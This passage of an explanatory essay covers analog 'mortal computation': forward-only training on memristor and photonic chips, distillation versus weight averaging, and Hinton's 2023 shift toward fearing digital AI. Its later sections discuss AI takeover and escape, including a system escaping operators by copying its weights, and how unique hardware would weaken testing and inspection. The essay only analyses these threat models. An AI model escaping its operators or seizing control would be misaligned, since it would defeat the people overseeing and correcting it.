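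With positive and negative data, the network reached an average accuracy of 89.5% over five runs. A second forward-only method, competitive forward learning, reached 89.6% with a single pass and no negative data. It assigns a group of units in each layer to each species and trains the correct group to respond differently from the rest. Backpropagation on the same devices reached 90.0%. The differences are well within the spread between runs, though five runs per method could easily be too few to detect a real gap of one point. In the 89.5% network, only the first layer learned from negative data and the second used the competitive rule, so the experiment did not test a stack of true FF layers.

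The team reports that trained networks keep their accuracy for at least a month. In measurements of individual circuits, a network trained with competitive forward learning lost no accuracy over two months, while one trained with backpropagation had lost about three points after one month. The team attributes the difference mainly to spare units in the competitive network's final layer, so it is not clear evidence that the learning rule itself preserves accuracy better.

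Much of the system was digital. The chip in the two-layer experiments could not multiply, so software measured every conductance and did the arithmetic with those values. The experiments show that imperfect devices can follow FF's updates well enough to learn, but not that FF can train a circuit whose behaviour nobody has measured.

The network's learned weights were not mortal in Hinton's sense either, because the software had a complete list of them at every step. In one test, the team rounded a trained network's weights to six levels and wrote them into the array by a conventional method. Accuracy was 90.62% before the rounding and 90.07% immediately after the weights were written.

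The paper also reports a 460-fold energy saving from a different way of writing weights. The usual procedure repeats pulses and measurements until the conductance reaches a target, which uses 387 picojoules, whereas a single low-voltage pulse would use a projected 0.84 picojoules on newer devices. On the array that learned to classify bears, a pulse used 35 picojoules, about 11 times less than the usual procedure. The saving does not come from FF, since the team also used single pulses for backpropagation.

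In simulations with the most irregular devices, forward-only methods lost accuracy and backpropagation could do better, probably because it needed fewer pulses. This is awkward for Hinton's proposal, because he had recommended FF for just this kind of hardware. But backpropagation used the devices' actual conductances in these simulations, and nobody would know those for hardware with unknown details.

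### Other ways to train a physical network

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, is designed for networks that settle into a state of low energy, as many physical systems do. The trainer fixes the input and lets the network settle, then pulls the output slightly towards the correct answer and lets it settle again. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the activities at the two ends of a connection and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull, the weight changes in proportion to

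$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(s_i^{\beta}s_j^{\beta} - s_i^{0}s_j^{0}\right),$$

where the superscripts mark the states with and without the pull. Jaiswal and colleagues note that one can see these updates as an approximation of backpropagation, which FF's updates are not. In return, signals have to travel both ways through every connection, which is difficult to build, according to Guo, Braun and colleagues. Scellier and Bengio tested the method in simulation on MNIST. On real devices, Renaudineau and colleagues cite earlier memristor experiments with a related rule, which also had to wait for the network to settle for every input.

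FFzero, the method that Guo, Braun and colleagues introduce, removes FF's remaining need to know the slopes within a layer. It gives each class a fixed random direction, and a layer's goodness for a class is how closely its output points that way. Training combines these scores into one objective $J$ for each layer, which is high when the output points towards the correct class and away from the others. To improve a layer with $n$ weights $w$, the trainer picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, shifts all the weights slightly forwards and backwards along it, and measures $J$ both times:

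$$w \leftarrow w + \lambda\, n\,\frac{J(w+\varepsilon u)-J(w-\varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}\,u.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. A single measurement gives only a rough estimate of the best direction, but the average over many random directions is correct. The errors also stay within one layer. In simulations on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, accuracy fell only slightly as networks grew to ten layers, though training with exact gradients still worked better. The method also worked in a simulated two-layer optical network, but Guo, Braun and colleagues have not yet tried it on a physical device.

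Guo, Aadhi and colleagues (2025), in *Fully analog end-to-end online training*, trained a real photonic chip without using a model of it. Its weights are microring resonators, tiny loops that guide light and respond differently when heated. The system shifts all the weights at random, measures how the final error changes and corrects each weight accordingly. The device had only two inputs and two weights. It learned to separate two groups of points with over 90% accuracy when the boundary was a straight line, and over 80% when the boundary was non-linear and digital electronics supplied the non-linearity.

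The chip also tolerated the drift that makes analog weights unreliable. A temperature change of 2 °C can alter its effective weights by up to 50%, but accuracy recovered quickly each time because training was continuous.

The team only simulated its larger network, which had 210 weights and one hidden layer. After 8,000 epochs, it reached 97.9% accuracy on a small classification problem, about the same as a digitally trained network. Deeper networks may be much harder to train this way. When Guo, Braun and colleagues shifted all the weights of a simulated network at once, accuracy fell as they added layers, eventually coming close to that of random guessing.

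## How knowledge passes between devices, and why Hinton changed his mind in 2023

A mortal device can pass on what it has learned only by teaching another device. The abstract of Hinton's May 2023 Cambridge lecture describes a younger analog computer learning to mimic the outputs of an older one. Hinton described this method, called distillation, as "a slow and painful process". Digital copies of a network can instead share what they learn by averaging their weights or weight changes, which is called weight sharing. The difference in speed became one of his main reasons for expecting digital machines to overtake people.

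### Learning from a teacher's outputs

Suppose an old chip sorts photographs into cats, dogs and cars, and its output for one photograph is 0.70 cat, 0.25 dog and 0.05 car. A new chip can learn more from these three numbers than from the label "cat" alone, because they also show that this cat looks somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a car. In Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), a New Yorker profile, Hinton compares this to an art lesson, where a student learns more from hearing that a painting is an odd Titian with something of Raphael in it than that it is simply a Titian.

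The difference is visible in the training step. Let $p_i$ be the target probability for class $i$ and $q_i$ the student's own probability, which it computes from a score $z_i$ for each class. The usual measure of error and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i,$$

so training pushes each score up or down in proportion to $p_i - q_i$. An untrained student might give each class a probability of one third. With the label as its target, the pushes are +0.67 for cat and −0.33 for both dog and car, as if the two wrong answers were equally wrong. With the old chip's output as its target, they are +0.37 for cat, −0.08 for dog and −0.28 for car. The student now lowers its score for car more than three times as much as its score for dog.

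Distillation doesn't require the weights of the old chip, the teacher. The new chip, the student, can have different wiring and a different number of units, as long as it can move its outputs towards the teacher's, so the method suits hardware that nobody can describe exactly. But the old chip has to last long enough to produce those outputs, and the student learns only from the examples that both chips receive. It also learns the teacher's mistakes. A laboratory could record the old chip's outputs digitally and keep using them for training after the chip failed, but the record would cover only the inputs tested before then.

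### Averaging the weights of identical copies

Suppose two digital copies of a network have the same weight, 0.50, in the same place and read different data. From its data, one copy computes a change of +0.04 and the other computes −0.02. Both apply the average, +0.01, which brings the weight to 0.51. They do the same for every other weight, so they remain identical and can repeat the exchange.

If there are $K$ copies with weights $w$, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the error of copy $k$ on its own data, one round of sharing is

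$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla \mathcal{L}_k(w) = w - \eta\,\nabla\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_k(w)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla \mathcal{L}_k$ lists how the error responds to a small change in each weight. The right-hand side is the step that a single machine would take after seeing all the data. Each copy therefore gets the benefit of data it has never read. This works only because the copies start each round with the same weights. Two digital networks that had trained separately from different starting points would usually damage each other by averaging.

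Averaging settings between analog chips can also introduce errors, even when their circuit plans match. Take the two-device column from the earlier example, where the right current is 12 microamps. Chip A needs settings of 50 and 20 microsiemens to produce it. Chip B's devices reach 90% and 120% of their settings, so it needs about 55.6 and 16.7. Averaging gives both chips settings of about 52.8 and 18.3. With the same voltages as before, chip A now delivers 12.4 microamps and chip B delivers 11.7, although both delivered the correct 12 before the averaging.

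The two devices in that example have the same role on each chip, but this may not be true of chips that have learned separately. Connection 17 might feed a unit that responds to ears on chip A and one that responds to wheels on chip B. Changes of +0.04 on one and −0.02 on the other would then be unrelated, and their average of +0.01 would be meaningless. If the hardware had grown without a fixed plan, connection 17 on chip A might have no counterpart on chip B. Chips similar enough to run the same set of weights are an intermediate case, and could perhaps average their changes with some loss of accuracy.

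### What changed between December 2022 and May 2023

When Hinton introduced mortal computation, he was willing to give up the convenience of copying a network in exchange for low power use. Rothman describes his work on the idea during his last few years at Google, which involved chips that would learn by varying their conductances. Each machine "would have to go to school", Hinton said, but its power use would fall from a megawatt to thirty watts. He compared the trade to that of a god in literature who gives up immortality for the woman he loves. Rothman adds that low power use encourages individuality, since the world can support billions of different brains, all learning continuously.

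Hinton changed his mind while trying to design analog language models. In an interview quoted on a page of notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that this was when he "began to fully realize the advantage of being digital." Thousands of machines could run the same weights, each read a different part of the internet, and then average their changes. Two people cannot do this because their neurons differ, so one has to say or do something and the other has to work out how to do the same. The comparison "got me scared", he said. In a later interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he had always believed that making digital AI more like the brain would make it smarter, until he realised that it already had something better.

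In February 2026, Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he had this realisation at the beginning of 2023, only weeks after the keynote. The analog work was probably not the only cause. Rothman reports that Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT, which astonished him by explaining a pun he had written about Fox News and the drug OxyContin.

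Hinton's technical comparison had hardly changed. The Cambridge abstract begins with the case for low-power analog hardware, much as he had made it in 2022, and then gives two advantages of digital computation. Copies can share knowledge quickly, and they can learn by backpropagation, which "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". In 2022, Hinton had treated backpropagation's need for exact hardware as a reason to look for another learning method, but now he treated it as a reason to favour exact hardware. He concluded that brains are probably much worse at picking up knowledge than digital systems of sufficient size, and that these systems might soon be much more intelligent than people.

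Hinton's two views are consistent, because in 2022 he was comparing how much power the machines use, and in 2023 he was comparing how much they can learn. A digital network can learn more and still use far too much power to run in a toaster.

In the abstract of a talk at MIT, Hinton extended the argument to whether people could control digital intelligences. He thought digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and war than people, since they are immortal and did not evolve. But he also thought that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably could not stop it.

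Literal immortality plays a small part in this argument. The abstract for Hinton's June 2025 lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, lists it separately from sharing. Stored weights can survive the total destruction of the hardware, which he thought might give digital beings "a different outlook on life". He used sharing, not survival, to explain why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

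### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton told Mitchell that a sentence conveys perhaps 100 bits, and that people in conversation share maybe ten bits per second "if we're lucky". By his figures, copies of a network with a trillion weights share on the order of a trillion bits each time they average. That is ten billion times as much as a sentence, and a speaker would need about 3,200 years to convey it at ten bits per second. Hinton summed up by saying that digital networks are "billions of times better than us at sharing", but the figure in the Bristol abstract was millions, so the ratio is best treated as rough.

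The trillion bits are also the size of the message, which can be much larger than the amount of new information in it. If a thousand copies each read ten sentences between two rounds of averaging, together they have read about a million bits of text. The averaged change consists of a trillion numbers, but it cannot contain more information about that text than the text itself. The gain in such a round is that each copy learns from a thousand times as much text as it has read. Hinton's figure fits better when somebody loads a finished network onto a new machine, which then has everything the network learned in training.

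### Huszár's two objections

In May 2023, the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár raised two objections to Hinton's argument. One was that sharing helps only if each copy learns enough from each experience to have something useful to share. Averaging can also dilute what a copy learns. If one copy in a thousand encounters a rare event that would change a weight by +0.04, and the other copies' data would leave that weight unchanged, averaging changes it by only +0.00004 in every copy.

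Using many copies can make up for some of this. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, told Rothman in 2023 that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas self-driving cars had needed hundreds of thousands of hours of training. If a digital driver needs 200,000 hours, 10,000 copies could collect them in 20 hours each, matching the teenager's time even though each copy learns far less per hour. This assumes that the copies meet different situations and lose little by averaging what they learn.

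Language models are evidence that the method works for text. They have absorbed far more than any person could read, and in his MIT abstract Hinton attributes this to sharing between copies. But a network could absorb that much by learning very little from each of an enormous number of sentences, so this evidence doesn't refute Huszár's point about learning from each experience.

Hinton told Mitchell that sharing will be an even bigger advantage for AI agents that act in the world, because a computer can read text at great speed but cannot speed up the world or the people it is waiting for. Experience is then scarce, which makes combining it more valuable but also makes learning little from each piece a bigger drawback. Workday, a business software company, notes in its account of a conversation with Hinton that standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, keep their weights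 frozen while they process a sequence. An agent built on one can use what it has just seen later in the same task, but it has no weight change to share until somebody trains it further. Later evidence therefore answers Huszár's objection fairly well for training on large collections of text, but much less well for learning while carrying out tasks.

Huszár also objected that failing to find a good analog learning rule does not show that none exists. Hinton allows for this with the phrase "yet found". But his conclusion is about biological computation, and the brain is analog hardware that learns by some rule nobody has identified, so the weaknesses of the rules engineers have invented are poor evidence about the brain's rule. Since 2023, researchers have also brought forward-only training to within a few points of backpropagation on some small image collections, though mostly in software.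 For these reasons, the argument from backpropagation is the weaker half of Hinton's case. The argument from sharing would hold even if someone discovered an excellent analog rule, because each device would still end up with weights that no other device could use.

### Would analog AI be safer?

In 2023, Wired reported a suggestion that analog AI might be safer because it cannot pool knowledge. If digital systems are powerful because thousands of copies share what they learn, a machine that has to learn alone should stay closer to human ability. A mortal system also could not escape its operators by sending its weights to another computer. Destroying the device would destroy what it had learned, unless it had already taught another device.

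That exception is a serious weakness because the student in distillation can be digital. Anyone with access to a mortal machine could train a digital network on its outputs, then run that network's weights on any number of computers. The protection also depends on analog chips being hard to copy, and engineers are working, for commercial reasons, to make copying easier. Even a single mortal machine might be dangerous. The gears to ascension expected that people would still have to find a way to live safely alongside such machines, with the added complication that the machines' brains might be impossible to copy perfectly.

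Mortal computation would make some safety work harder. A company can test one copy of a digital model and know that the other copies have the same weights. If every device has learned separately, a good test result for one is weaker evidence about another, and inspectors cannot assume that a given connection does the same thing in each. The commenter nicky raised a related concern, calling mortal hardware an "opaque black-box" that might not do what its owner wants.

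The suggestion would be most useful if developers chose analog hardware for their most capable systems. But Hinton's comparison implies that digital systems will learn more, which gives developers a reason to choose digital hardware instead. They might use analog hardware in household devices to save power, but those are not the systems he was most worried about.

### Mind uploading

Hinton also rejected mind uploading, the idea that people could become immortal by moving their minds into computers, because weights depend on hardware. "It's nonsense," he told Radical Ventures in December 2022. The meaning of a brain's weights depends on where the connections go and how each neuron responds, so one person's weights would be useless in another's head. Hinton called uploading impossible because it would have to include all the connectivity, the transmission delays, the exact behaviour of every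 neuron, how recent activity changes that behaviour, and the chemicals in the local blood supply.

Hinton argues convincingly that copying the weights alone is not enough. He gives a long list of requirements for copying everything else as well, but no reason why nobody could ever meet them or why a copy would need every item to be exact. Nicky, who watched the talk, reported hearing no refutation of uploading.

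The gears to ascension replied that Hinton had himself described a way to do it: distillation. They proposed to scan a device, use a trained AI system to convert the scan into settings for new hardware, and then correct the approximate copy by distillation from the original. They accepted Hinton's point that a system which has learned to exploit its own errors will behave differently when somebody copies its internal state, because small details add up. But they thought the copy could relearn what it had lost, and that the result might be better than with distillation alone.

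Engineers already do something close to this with analog chips. They write approximate weights into a chip and fine-tune some of them. Büchel and colleagues also combined copying with distillation in their hardware-aware training, which reduced the accuracy that copies lost. They started from the original model's weights and trained the network to match that model's outputs, though they did this before putting the weights onto the simulated chips. Hinton's word "impossible" is therefore too strong for devices with a known design and modest errors.

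A brain is a much harder case, because distillation could supply only a small part of what is needed. At Hinton's figure of ten bits per second, a person who talked for sixteen hours a day would produce about 17 billion bits in eighty years. Rothman puts the number of connections in a brain at a hundred trillion or more, which leaves at most one bit for every 6,000 connections. A student trained on this speech could learn to talk very much like the person and still lack most of the memories the person never mentioned. The scan would have to supply the rest, and nobody has shown that a scan could capture enough of a living brain to do so.

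The gears to ascension suggested another route: keeping the brain and its replacement tightly linked while both continue to learn. The replacement could then learn from signals inside the brain, which carry far more information than speech. They thought the two would come to function as one conscious entity, and that this would count as uploading. Whether it would preserve the person depends on what makes someone the same person, and showing that the outputs match cannot settle that question.
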